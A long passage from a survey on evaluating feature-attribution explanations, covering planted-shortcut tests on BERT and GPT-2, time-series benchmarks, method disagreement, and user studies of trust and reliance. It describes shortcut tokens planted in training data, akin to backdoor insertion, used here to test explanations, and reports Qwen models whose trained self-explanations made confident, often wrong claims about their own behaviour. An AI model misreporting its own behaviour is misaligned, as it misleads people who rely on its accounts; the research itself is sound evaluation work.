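Details that papers often leave out had large effects. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced precision on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4, because positive and negative numbers cancel. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of reference mattered more than increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

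These shortcuts are extreme, since the tokens occur nowhere else and always predict the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names instead. They inserted one name into a few positive film reviews and another into a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The model classified 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% when they contained the name planted in negative reviews. It still used the rest of the review, so this test is closer to the partial reliance on shortcuts expected in a real model.

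Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether an attribution method gives the planted name higher scores than a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method, head-based token attribution, separated planted from random names better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method selects the attention heads that push the output most strongly towards a label. For each token, it multiplies the head's attention weight by the evidence for the label that the head takes from that token, then adds up the results. It produced a wider gap than LIME between the scores of planted and random names, and it needs one forward pass where LIME needs 3,000.

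The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how the model processed these same shortcuts. They acknowledge that it can assign importance to a full stop if the model has gathered information from the whole sentence there. Switching off the selected heads provided stronger evidence that they matter, because it reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6.

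The study uses more realistic shortcuts, but it tests them on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests attribution on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it masks tokens to do so and therefore has the same problems as removal tests. Planting a shortcut also requires training a model on altered data, which takes more compute for larger models and produces a different model from the one people already use.

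### When the two kinds of test disagree

Planted data can also test the removal tests themselves. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) followed up their finding of class differences in real data by planting a level shift, pulse, wave or trend in noise. The pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in four of the eight datasets, and twice as long in the other four. They explained two convolutional networks with gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

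A longer pattern is easier to hit by chance, so they adjusted the area under the precision-recall curve, $A$, for the share $p$ of the series that the pattern covers:

$$A'=\frac{A-p}{1-p}$$

If the pattern covers 40% of a series and the area is 0.7, the adjusted score is 0.5. A random ranking scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Averaged over networks and methods, the known-answer scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score, which measures the effect of removal, was higher for class 0 in six. The two measures also agreed poorly on individual series, with average rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 depending on the dataset and class.

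The known-answer test and the removal test can disagree widely. For occlusion explanations of the ResNet, the known-answer score was 0.31 for the weak wave and 0.68 for the strong one. The degradation scores from the removal test, with zeros as the replacement, were 0.56 and 0.23. A researcher who ran only the removal test would have concluded that the explanations were much better for the weak wave.

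Baer and colleagues conclude that removal tests do not reliably show whether an attribution has found the distinguishing pattern. The known-answer test may also be flawed. A network may detect a level shift by its edges, and an explanation that marks only the edges would be faithful but have low recall. When waves differ only in length, the evidence that a wave is short includes the quiet stretch after it ends, which lies outside the mask. Part of the disagreement between the tests may therefore arise because the known-answer test is based on where the researchers put the pattern, while the removal test depends on what the network uses.

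A network can also find unintended clues in a time series. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, warns that the generating process may leave systematic differences between the classes outside the pattern. Standardizing each series can create such differences. Suppose the background noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a wave with an amplitude of 1 or 2, depending on the class, covers 40% of the series. After rescaling to an overall standard deviation of 1, the noise outside the wave has a standard deviation of 0.91 for the weak wave and 0.75 for the strong one. A network could then partly recognize the class from the noise alone. The 2025 study also standardized its series, so its networks had this clue if it rescaled each series separately.

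The paper introduces a free Python package, also called xaitimesynth, that makes such problems easier to investigate. Until now, research groups have usually written their own code to generate planted data. The package combines backgrounds such as noise, random walks and seasonal cycles with patterns at fixed or random positions, and records the mask automatically. Each channel can have its own pattern, so researchers can check for the channel errors that Ismail and colleagues found. A short configuration file defines a dataset, so another group can reproduce it exactly or change one property at a time.

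Besides precision and recall, the package can measure the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask, or check whether the highest score falls there. It does not train networks or produce explanations, so users can combine it with any attribution software. With it, researchers can also show people explanations whose errors are known, as a study in the next section does. The package cannot guarantee that a network relies on the planted pattern, so users still need a control like the one in the text experiments.

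### Randomizing the weights

Some fidelity checks don't require known answers. One is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, which should change any explanation that describes what the network has learned. A heatmap that looks the same afterwards must reflect the input or the architecture instead.

*Time to Focus* (2022) compared attribution methods for time series and found that most depended heavily on the model's weights. The exception was Guided Backpropagation, which depended less on the layers closest to the output. This gradient method discards negative values on the way back through the network.

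A method can also fail because of how it replaces missing words. *Double Trouble* (2021) examines a method that replaces a word with substitutes from a language model and measures how much the classifier's output changes. When the researchers randomized the last layer of BERT classifiers, this method's scores changed sign less often than those from plain deletion, and the average change in size was about 1.5 times smaller. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomizations. As with generated sensor readings, the language model can predict "hot" from the surrounding words, so the word scores near zero regardless of the classifier.

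Passing this check is weak evidence of fidelity. Gradient times input depends on the weights by definition, but it ranked BERT's planted token first in only 29% of the short film-review sentences.

A related check compares explanations of an untrained network with random scores. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports that the explanations had higher fidelity and counts this as a failure. That conclusion is doubtful because an untrained network still computes its output from the words in a definite way, so an accurate explanation should have higher fidelity than random scores. The result would be a problem only if the explanation suggested that the network had learned something about the task.

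### Training again and changing the input

In the same paper, text classifiers trained from different random starting weights received different word rankings, even when the models were functionally equivalent. This variation matters to a user who treats an explanation as a fact about the task, since another training run might have produced a different explanation. But the variation does not show that either explanation is wrong, because one network may rely on "charming" and another on "funny" in the same review.

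Explanations can be more consistent when they score larger units of text. *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to compare sentence scores with token scores. Sentence scores were more similar than token scores across two training runs in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and differed more between a trained and an untrained model in 10 of 12. Two short lists of sentences overlap by chance more easily than two long lists of words. This could explain the first result, but not both.

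A user can repeat the explanation on one fixed network to separate noise in the method from differences between networks. Gradients should give the same scores every time. LIME and kernel SHAP draw new samples on each run, so their scores may vary, and any difference between runs of the same method is sampling error.

Stability under small changes to the input is a separate property. A common measure takes the largest relative change in the scores over all disturbances $\delta$ up to a chosen size $r$:

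$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

Suppose a tiny disturbance to a heart recording changes the scores of two segments from (3, 4) to (4, 3) while the model's output stays the same. The change has a length of 1.41 and the original scores have a length of 5, so the relative change is 0.28.

In *Time to Focus*, methods that alter the input were more stable than gradient methods, but gradient methods did better on infidelity, the error in predicting how the output changes when the input does. A more stable method is therefore not necessarily more accurate. A method that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable, and when a small change in the input sharply changes the network's output, the explanation should change too. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, for example by altering an input so that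 its explanation changes but the prediction does not.

### Agreement between methods

Users often run several methods and trust a result that the methods share. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measured how often methods agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ units that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method ranks "good", "very", "movie" and another ranks "very", "good", "movie", their feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

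For an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic, the paper compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, one of the better results. In a 40-word article, two random lists of 11 words would have a feature agreement of about 0.28 and a rank agreement of about 0.03, so these methods agreed more than random lists would, but far from fully. Over all words, LIME's rank correlation with other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

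Time-series methods seem to agree more. *Time to Focus* found high correlations between most of the methods it compared, with Dynamask and kernel SHAP as the exceptions. Dynamask's masks measure something different from gradients, so the two need not look alike.

Agreement between two methods does not prove that either is faithful, because both can make the same error. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference had identical precision on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Both missed the single planted token in 71% of the short film-review sentences. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) describes a similar objection by Neely and colleagues, who question whether agreement with LIME or Integrated Gradients shows that attention weights are a valid explanation.

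Disagreement between methods is not proof of an error either. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that it comes mainly from differences in how methods measure an effect, not in their quality. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, BERT classified a film review that mentioned "eastwood". Gradient length gave the name the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in between. Gradient length measures how sensitive the model is to the name but not in which direction, while the lowest scores mean that the name counted against the predicted label. Both results can be correct, but a developer who wants to know whether the model has linked the actor to good reviews needs a score with a sign.

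## What people learn about the model from explanations

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion about a model even from an accurate explanation. To test what readers have learned, researchers ask them to predict the model's output, describe the rule it follows or find its faults. Someone can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

### Predicting a classifier from highlighted curves

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. Baer and colleagues used this task in 2026 to test how much errors in an explanation matter to its readers. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them artificial series of 200 measurements. Each series was a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, with a peak added for class A or a valley for class B. The peak or valley covered 30 measurements at a random place.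 The random walk produced bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find without help.

The help was a coloured band drawn over the curve. One group saw a band that covered the planted region, with some noise to make it look like a real attribution. For three other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the band sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the region. Each participant first predicted the class of 20 series, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

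| Overlap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive (95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017). Between 70% and 55%, the data rule out a further loss of 0.10 or more. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70%. But accuracy at 70% was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall, so a steady decline could also have flattened out below 70%.

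The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct bands, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test series correctly, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time, but many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right.

The people who predicted well were also not always the ones who named the right pattern. Of the 23 accurate predictors, 12 named the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used, nine named something else and two named no pattern. Some of those 11 may have learned to recognize the shapes without being able to describe them. In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern got fewer than 16 predictions right. Some of them may not have understood the rule, because the answers were short and just mentioning "peaks" could count as correct.

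People were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct bands, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

The AI in this experiment was simulated and followed the same rule that generated the data, so the results concern how people read explanations, not how well any network or attribution method works. The band showed readers where to look but not which class to infer, so they had to work out the rule even when the band was perfectly placed. No group worked without a band, so the study cannot show whether the badly shifted ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

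### Predicting text classifiers

Forward simulation is too easy if the explanation reveals the output, as LIME explanations do when they display the surrogate's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid this. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

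Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them. A person who judged every review correctly but knew nothing about the model would therefore score about 50%. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain in the second round to the explanations, although a second attempt at the same items might raise scores by itself.

In one study, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics tried to predict the output of a film-review classifier. Without explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time. The five explanation methods changed this by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The estimated change for LIME was +1.0 ± 9.6 points, so the study could have missed a useful benefit or a real harm.

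Only two of the 20 comparisons in the paper showed a significant gain. LIME added 11.3 points for a network that predicted income from a table of personal data. A method that compares each input with a similar known example added 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests, averaged over both kinds of data. Neither result is secure, because we would expect one false positive among 20 comparisons.

One item from the counterfactual test shows how an explanation can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited version, "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", and the output changed to negative. Anchors had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive rating, but that rule no longer applied once the word was gone. LIME gave small weights to five words, including the three that changed, so its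 explanation didn't suggest that changing those three would reverse the output. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change after seeing an explanation.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. On the text task, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings could not replace the test.

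The best explanation may depend on how much time the reader has. In a user study reported in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), explanations that closely matched the model near the input helped people with forward simulation when they had no time pressure. Under time pressure, the explanation's brevity mattered more.

### Language models as test readers

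Recent studies often use language models in place of human readers, which makes it cheap to test many explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes such a test as a comparison of two predictions:

$$\hat y^{(1)}_{\text{cf}}=P(x,y,x_{\text{cf}}),\qquad \hat y^{(2)}_{\text{cf}}=P(x,y,e,x_{\text{cf}})$$

Here $P$ is the predictor, $x$ is a question with its context, $y$ is the model's answer and $e$ is the explanation. The predictor predicts the model's answer to $x_{\text{cf}}$, a different question about the same context. The explanation is useful if the predictor is right more often with $e$ than without it.

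In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the behaviour of a small and a very large Qwen model. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour did not improve the predictions. After the Qwen models received extra training, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. These explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, many of them wrong.

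People might respond to explanations differently from the language models that stand in for them in automated tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation. For example, a strong language model asked whether another model will name Canberra as Australia's capital can answer from its own knowledge. The explanation then doesn't improve the prediction, even if it would have helped a person who knew less. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues in which explanations helped more on tasks that require a skill than on those that require knowledge.

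*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests how well both people and language models predict a model's behavior from its explanations. It notes that being able to do this can be seen as a special case of faithfulness. But an explanation could also help a reader predict the model's answers by listing what they will be in similar cases, without describing how the model reaches them.

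### Three tasks with highlighted text

A reader may also want to compare two models or to check a doubtful output. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested explanations of small convolutional networks with three tasks:

1. **Choose the better model.** Readers saw the same text twice, with the three most important fragments for each of two models highlighted. Both models had predicted the same class. Readers chose the model that seemed more reasonable.
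2. **Guess the output.** Readers saw only the three most important fragments behind a confident prediction and guessed the class.
3. **Judge an uncertain output.** Readers saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and three fragments for and three against the prediction. They then guessed the true class without seeing the text.

Crowdworkers judged Amazon reviews, and students and graduates judged scientific abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics. A correct answer scored 1 if the reader was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5. In the second task, an answer was correct if it matched the model's prediction, even when the model was wrong. The networks had misclassified half of the texts. The table shows average scores for some of the nine methods. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find which of the phrases picked out by the network's filters contributed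 most to the predicted class.

| Method | Better model: reviews | Better model: abstracts | Guess output: reviews | Guess output: abstracts | Uncertain output: reviews | Uncertain output: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
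| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

LIME's explanations were the best for helping people guess the network's output, and they worked nearly as well when the network was wrong. LRP's single words did slightly worse on the abstracts than random phrases, which contain more context. A high score on this task shows that the fragments are typical of the predicted class, but not that the network used them, because a method could do well by choosing any words that people associate with that class.

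When the network was uncertain, readers of the Amazon reviews did well if its prediction was right and badly if it was wrong, so the two results nearly cancelled out. LRP's phrases helped somewhat with the abstracts. In one case, the network classified a computer-science abstract as physics, and LRP's evidence for physics was the phrase "derive policy gradients". Because the phrase comes from machine learning, it was unconvincing evidence for physics and helped the reader confidently choose computer science.

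The first task most closely resembles finding a fault in a model. The poor review classifier was trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, which reduced its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.81. No explanation method helped readers identify it significantly better than random highlights did. The poor abstract classifier was trained on only a narrow range of topics. LRP's phrases scored 0.24 for helping readers identify it when both models had classified the text correctly, but −0.01 when both were wrong.

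### Finding and repairing faults

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment in which crowdworkers compared explanations from two newsgroup classifiers. The first relied on words from message headers, and the second was trained without many of these misleading words. Participants usually chose the second, which worked better on new web pages, whereas a choice based on accuracy on the original messages would have favoured the first.

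They then asked crowdworkers with no expertise in machine learning to repair the original classifier:

1. Ten people each saw explanations of ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked words that the classifier should not use.
2. The researchers removed each person's words and trained a new classifier, which gave ten classifiers.
3. Five new people repeated the task for each classifier, which gave 50, and a third round gave 250.

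Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants never saw those pages. Each path through the three rounds took about 11 minutes of human work. Participants removed about 200 words per path when the software chose a varied set of messages to explain, compared with 157 when it chose messages at random.

This fault was unusually easy to recognize and repair. The header words were plainly irrelevant, whereas an undertrained review classifier probably relies on many of the same sensible words as a good one. The newsgroup classifier also used a fixed list of words, so removing a word from the list stopped the classifier from using it. A neural network that reads words in context might still find the same clue in neighbouring words.

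The same team ran a small experiment with a classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. After seeing ten of its predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use. That number rose to 25 after they saw explanations of the same predictions. The increase is large, although the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations.

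An explanation can expose a shortcut only if the method detects it. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, gradient times input usually failed to rank the decisive token first, so a developer who read only those explanations could easily have missed the shortcut.

Shortcuts in medical signals can be harder to recognize because they may not correspond to any visible part of the curve. The frequency scores from Kechris and colleagues exposed a fault in the heart-rate model, but the researchers knew the true pulse and did not test whether a clinician would have noticed the fault.

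Some shortcuts could look medically sensible. Suppose the recorders in one hospital ward add a faint 50 Hz hum to every electrocardiogram, and the patients in that ward are sicker than average. A network could learn to associate the hum with illness. Because the hum runs through the whole recording, a heatmap over time might highlight the heartbeats, and a cardiologist would see nothing wrong. Frequency scores could reveal the hum as a single peak at 50 Hz.

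### Reading highlighted words

Readers may not take an explanation's scores at face value, even when it displays them directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words randomly shaded in different strengths of red. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

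The shade had by far the strongest effect, as it should. But at the same shade, longer words received higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rise at first because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings also increased over the session and were lower for words in longer sentences.

Participants' own opinions about the text also influenced their ratings. They rated words with a strongly positive or negative meaning higher than the shade alone would explain. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would matter. If a network does rely on a full stop, perhaps because it gathers information there, a reader like this would underestimate the full stop's importance.

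Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with German sentences and a fact-checking task, and again in English with scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while a word's position and capitalization affected them only in the German one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the effects of length and capitalization with SHAP values on Wikipedia sentences, and found that adjacent words can also affect how people interpret a word's score.

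These distortions could matter most for short words such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence but have a small coloured area. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length in Schuff and colleagues' tests. Adjusting the colours to compensate for expected errors reduced the drift over the session. The studies measured how important people thought a word was, so it is unclear how much these distortions would affect people's predictions of what the model will do.

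The form of the highlighted text also influenced the readers in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's first task. When two explanations were similar in quality, they preferred the one with more highlighted fragments. Some also marked down fragments that crossed a sentence boundary, which made it harder to judge the model by the content of the explanation.

### Curves in colour and in words

Another limitation of colouring a curve is that it marks a location without identifying the pattern there. When Baer and colleagues asked what the AI used, 23 of their 200 participants described only the coloured areas, not the curve. The location of those areas was unrelated to the class, so participants could not have learned the answer from it.

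Simplifying the curve is one possible remedy. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) evaluates algorithms that redraw a series with fewer segments, measuring how many segments remain and how often the classifier gives the simplified series the same label. It reports that simplification works particularly well for seasonal series. However, neither measure tests whether a person understands the simplified curve, which may still be hard to interpret even if it gets the same label.

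Another option is to describe the attribution in words. In the master's thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) compared two ways to do this. One filled in a fixed template with the most important channels and time steps. The other had the language model Llama 3 70B write an explanation from the attribution scores.

The language model made errors when it had to find the important scores itself. In a test on artificial data, it received 240 scores and a threshold for ignoring low ones, but still described some near-zero scores as influential. Giving it only the important points solved this. With motion-sensor recordings, the language model sometimes mistook attribution scores for sensor readings and inferred movements from them, until an instruction against this was added to the prompt.

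Twelve people compared the template's text with the language model's for the motion recordings, and preferred the language model's in 77.8% of responses. The nine non-experts also rated it as more faithful, although the template took its points directly from the attribution scores and so could not misreport them. Pourghasem suggests that the template's text may have seemed less faithful because it was less clear. The significance tests appear to treat 108 ratings from nine people as independent, which would overstate the certainty of this result. Participants never had to predict the classifier's output, which would have shown whether they learned more from the text they preferred.

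The three experts favoured a combination of text and plots in 81% of their responses, and the non-experts did so in 68% of theirs. One expert who sometimes preferred text alone had difficulty reading the more complex plots because of colour blindness.

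## Effects of explanations on trust and reliance

People who use a model at work have to decide whether to follow its output, but they may never need to predict that output. An explanation can change how much they trust the model and how often they follow its output. It can increase one and decrease the other, so researchers have to measure both.

### Measuring trust

Questionnaires measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements about a system. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, averaged the answers to 19 such items. Some concern the system's reliability and predictability, and others the person's general tendency to trust, their attitude towards the system's engineers and their familiarity with such systems. An explanation of a single output can hardly change someone's general tendency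 to trust, so including items like this may dilute the explanation's effect on the average.

A single question can be enough to measure trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked "How much do you trust the algorithm?" after every decision and used a five-item scale after every third one. The two measures gave the same results. Asking after every decision also shows whether trust falls when the model makes a mistake, which a questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show.

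A high trust rating is a good result only if the model deserves it. Ideally, trust would match the model's trustworthiness, but Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, consider this practically impossible to verify. They instead test whether people trust a better model more than a worse one. In one scenario, participants rated an image classifier with 99% accuracy in testing and 80% in validation, and another with 95% and 90%. The second deserves more trust because the first's larger gap suggests that it had memorized its examples. By this standard, an explanation that raised trust in both classifiers equally would not have helped.

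### Counting warranted and unwarranted reliance

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, measured reliance by recording how often people revised their own predictions to match the model's. They also asked people how much they trusted the model. This measure of reliance requires each person to make one prediction before seeing the model's output and another afterwards. It counts only cases in which the person's first prediction differs from the model's, since otherwise there is nothing to revise.

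Some of these revisions are improvements and others are mistakes, so they need separate rates:

$$R_{\text{warranted}}=\frac{\text{switches to a right output}}{\text{disagreements where the model is right}}$$

$$R_{\text{unwarranted}}=\frac{\text{switches to a wrong output}}{\text{disagreements where the model is wrong}}$$

Suppose a moderator labels 100 comments as offensive or harmless and disagrees with the model on 40 of them. The model is right about 30 of the 40 and wrong about 10. The table shows how often the moderator might switch to the model's label:

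| | Model right (30 comments) | Model wrong (10 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 18 switches (60%) | 2 switches (20%) |
| With explanations | 24 switches (80%) | 6 switches (60%) |

Without explanations, the moderator labels 26 of the 40 items correctly, 18 by switching to right outputs and 8 by refusing to follow wrong ones. With explanations, the total is 28. Accuracy has risen slightly, but the moderator has become worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between the rates of switching to right outputs and to wrong ones has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20.

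Whether such a change helps depends on how often the model is right. If it were right about only 20 of the 40 comments, the same rates would give 28 correct labels without explanations and 24 with them. Reporting only final accuracy, or only the total number of switches, would hide this dependence.

The two-decision design makes people think about each case before they see the model's output, which they may not do at work. It also ignores cases in which the person and the model make the same mistake, although an explanation could make the person more certain of that mistake.

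Hunsicker and colleagues asked for only one decision, a rating from 0 to 100, and measured its distance from the model's score. If the model gives 20 and the person gives 35, the distance is 15. Someone could have arrived at a number similar to the model's independently, so a small distance does not prove that they followed the model. But if two randomly assigned groups see the same scores and only one sees explanations, a difference in average distance is evidence that the explanations affected reliance.

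### Highlighted words in tweets

Papenmeier and colleagues recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave valid data, for a study about detecting offensive tweets. Each participant first labelled 15 tweets alone. They then labelled the same tweets with a classifier's help, but were told that these were "very similar" tweets. Because the tweets were the same, any changed label could count as a response to the classifier.

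The three classifiers were a convolutional network with 97% accuracy, a simpler model with 76%, and a copy of the network trained on reversed labels, with 3%. Participants saw either no explanation, four words highlighted as the most important to the classifier, or four words highlighted at random. The important words were chosen using L2X, which trains a selector to find them, for the two networks, and using the model's coefficients for the simpler model.

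Papenmeier and colleagues checked the explanations by running each classifier on the four highlighted words alone. The best classifier gave the same label as it did for the full tweet in 98% of cases, but it did so in 74% of cases even with random words.

The table shows average stated trust and how often people switched to the classifier's label, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Switches to right labels | Switches to wrong labels |
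|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 97% | selected | 2.7 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 76% | selected | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3% | selected | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Accuracy affected stated trust the most. Explanations never raised it, and random highlights lowered it for the 76% classifier.

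With the best classifier, people who saw the selected words reported less trust than those who saw no explanation, but they adopted the classifier's errors six times as often. They adopted its correct labels only slightly more often, so nearly all the extra reliance was unwarranted.

The size of this effect is very uncertain, because each person saw only one error from the best classifier. There were about 32 people per condition, so a rate of 0.36 corresponds to 11 or 12 people and 0.06 to about two. The difference of 0.30 has a margin of error of roughly 0.19. Papenmeier and colleagues used ten sets of tweets, so the result also depends on about ten particular errors, some of which may have come with unusually persuasive highlights. The 76% classifier made three or four errors per set, and explanations made almost no difference to how often people followed those errors.

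Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable, and say that the measure needs validation. They suggest that people pay less attention to a classifier that is nearly always right, and then accept a label more readily if it comes with any reason. They compare this with a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a meaningless one. This explanation remains a guess because the tweet study did not measure attention.

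They also conclude that faithful explanations cannot mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was wrong about almost every tweet, which anyone would notice within a few examples. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time is a more realistic danger.

The unfaithful explanations also looked nonsensical because their words were random, so the study cannot separate the effect of low fidelity from that of low plausibility. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test explanations that look sensible but do not reflect the model, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider the most dangerous case.

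The predictability ratings were also misleading. Without explanations, people gave the 97% classifier 3.2 and the 3% classifier 2.1, although the two were equally predictable because the second always gave the opposite label to the first. People seem to have rated how often the classifier agreed with them rather than how well they could have predicted its labels.

### When the advice is wrong

An explanation could help people reject a wrong output by showing them where the model went wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues designed their study to give explanations a good chance of doing this. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants fitted a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants saw the CV and a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

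Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, including final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. Hunsicker and colleagues made the charts by hand. When a score was too low, they also shifted the bars downwards, so that a reader could find the error by comparing the chart with the CV. For example, one chart had a strongly negative bar for an applicant's final grade, although the CV showed the grade was above average.

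The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, participants who saw charts gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than participants who saw none. The charts also raised participants' belief that they understood the algorithm, from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

These explanations were faithful, because the bars matched the score they were meant to explain. People apparently treated them as support for the score instead of checking them against the CV. This fits the way charts and highlights present their content as reasons for an output. It also suggests that better attribution methods alone would not prevent unwarranted reliance.

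The evidence is limited because the difference in behaviour comes from an exploratory analysis, the algorithm was simulated, and six graduate students set the "true" suitability of each applicant. Only 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters. All the wrong scores were too low, so the study does not show how people would respond to scores that were too high.

Other studies give mixed results on whether explanations help. Hunsicker and colleagues cite some in which local explanations helped people detect errors, and others, including a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which they may have led to overreliance. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite Bansal and colleagues for the finding that explanations help only when the AI outperforms people working alone. This pattern could arise even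 if people learned nothing from the explanations. If the model is usually right when it disagrees with a person, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their decisions.

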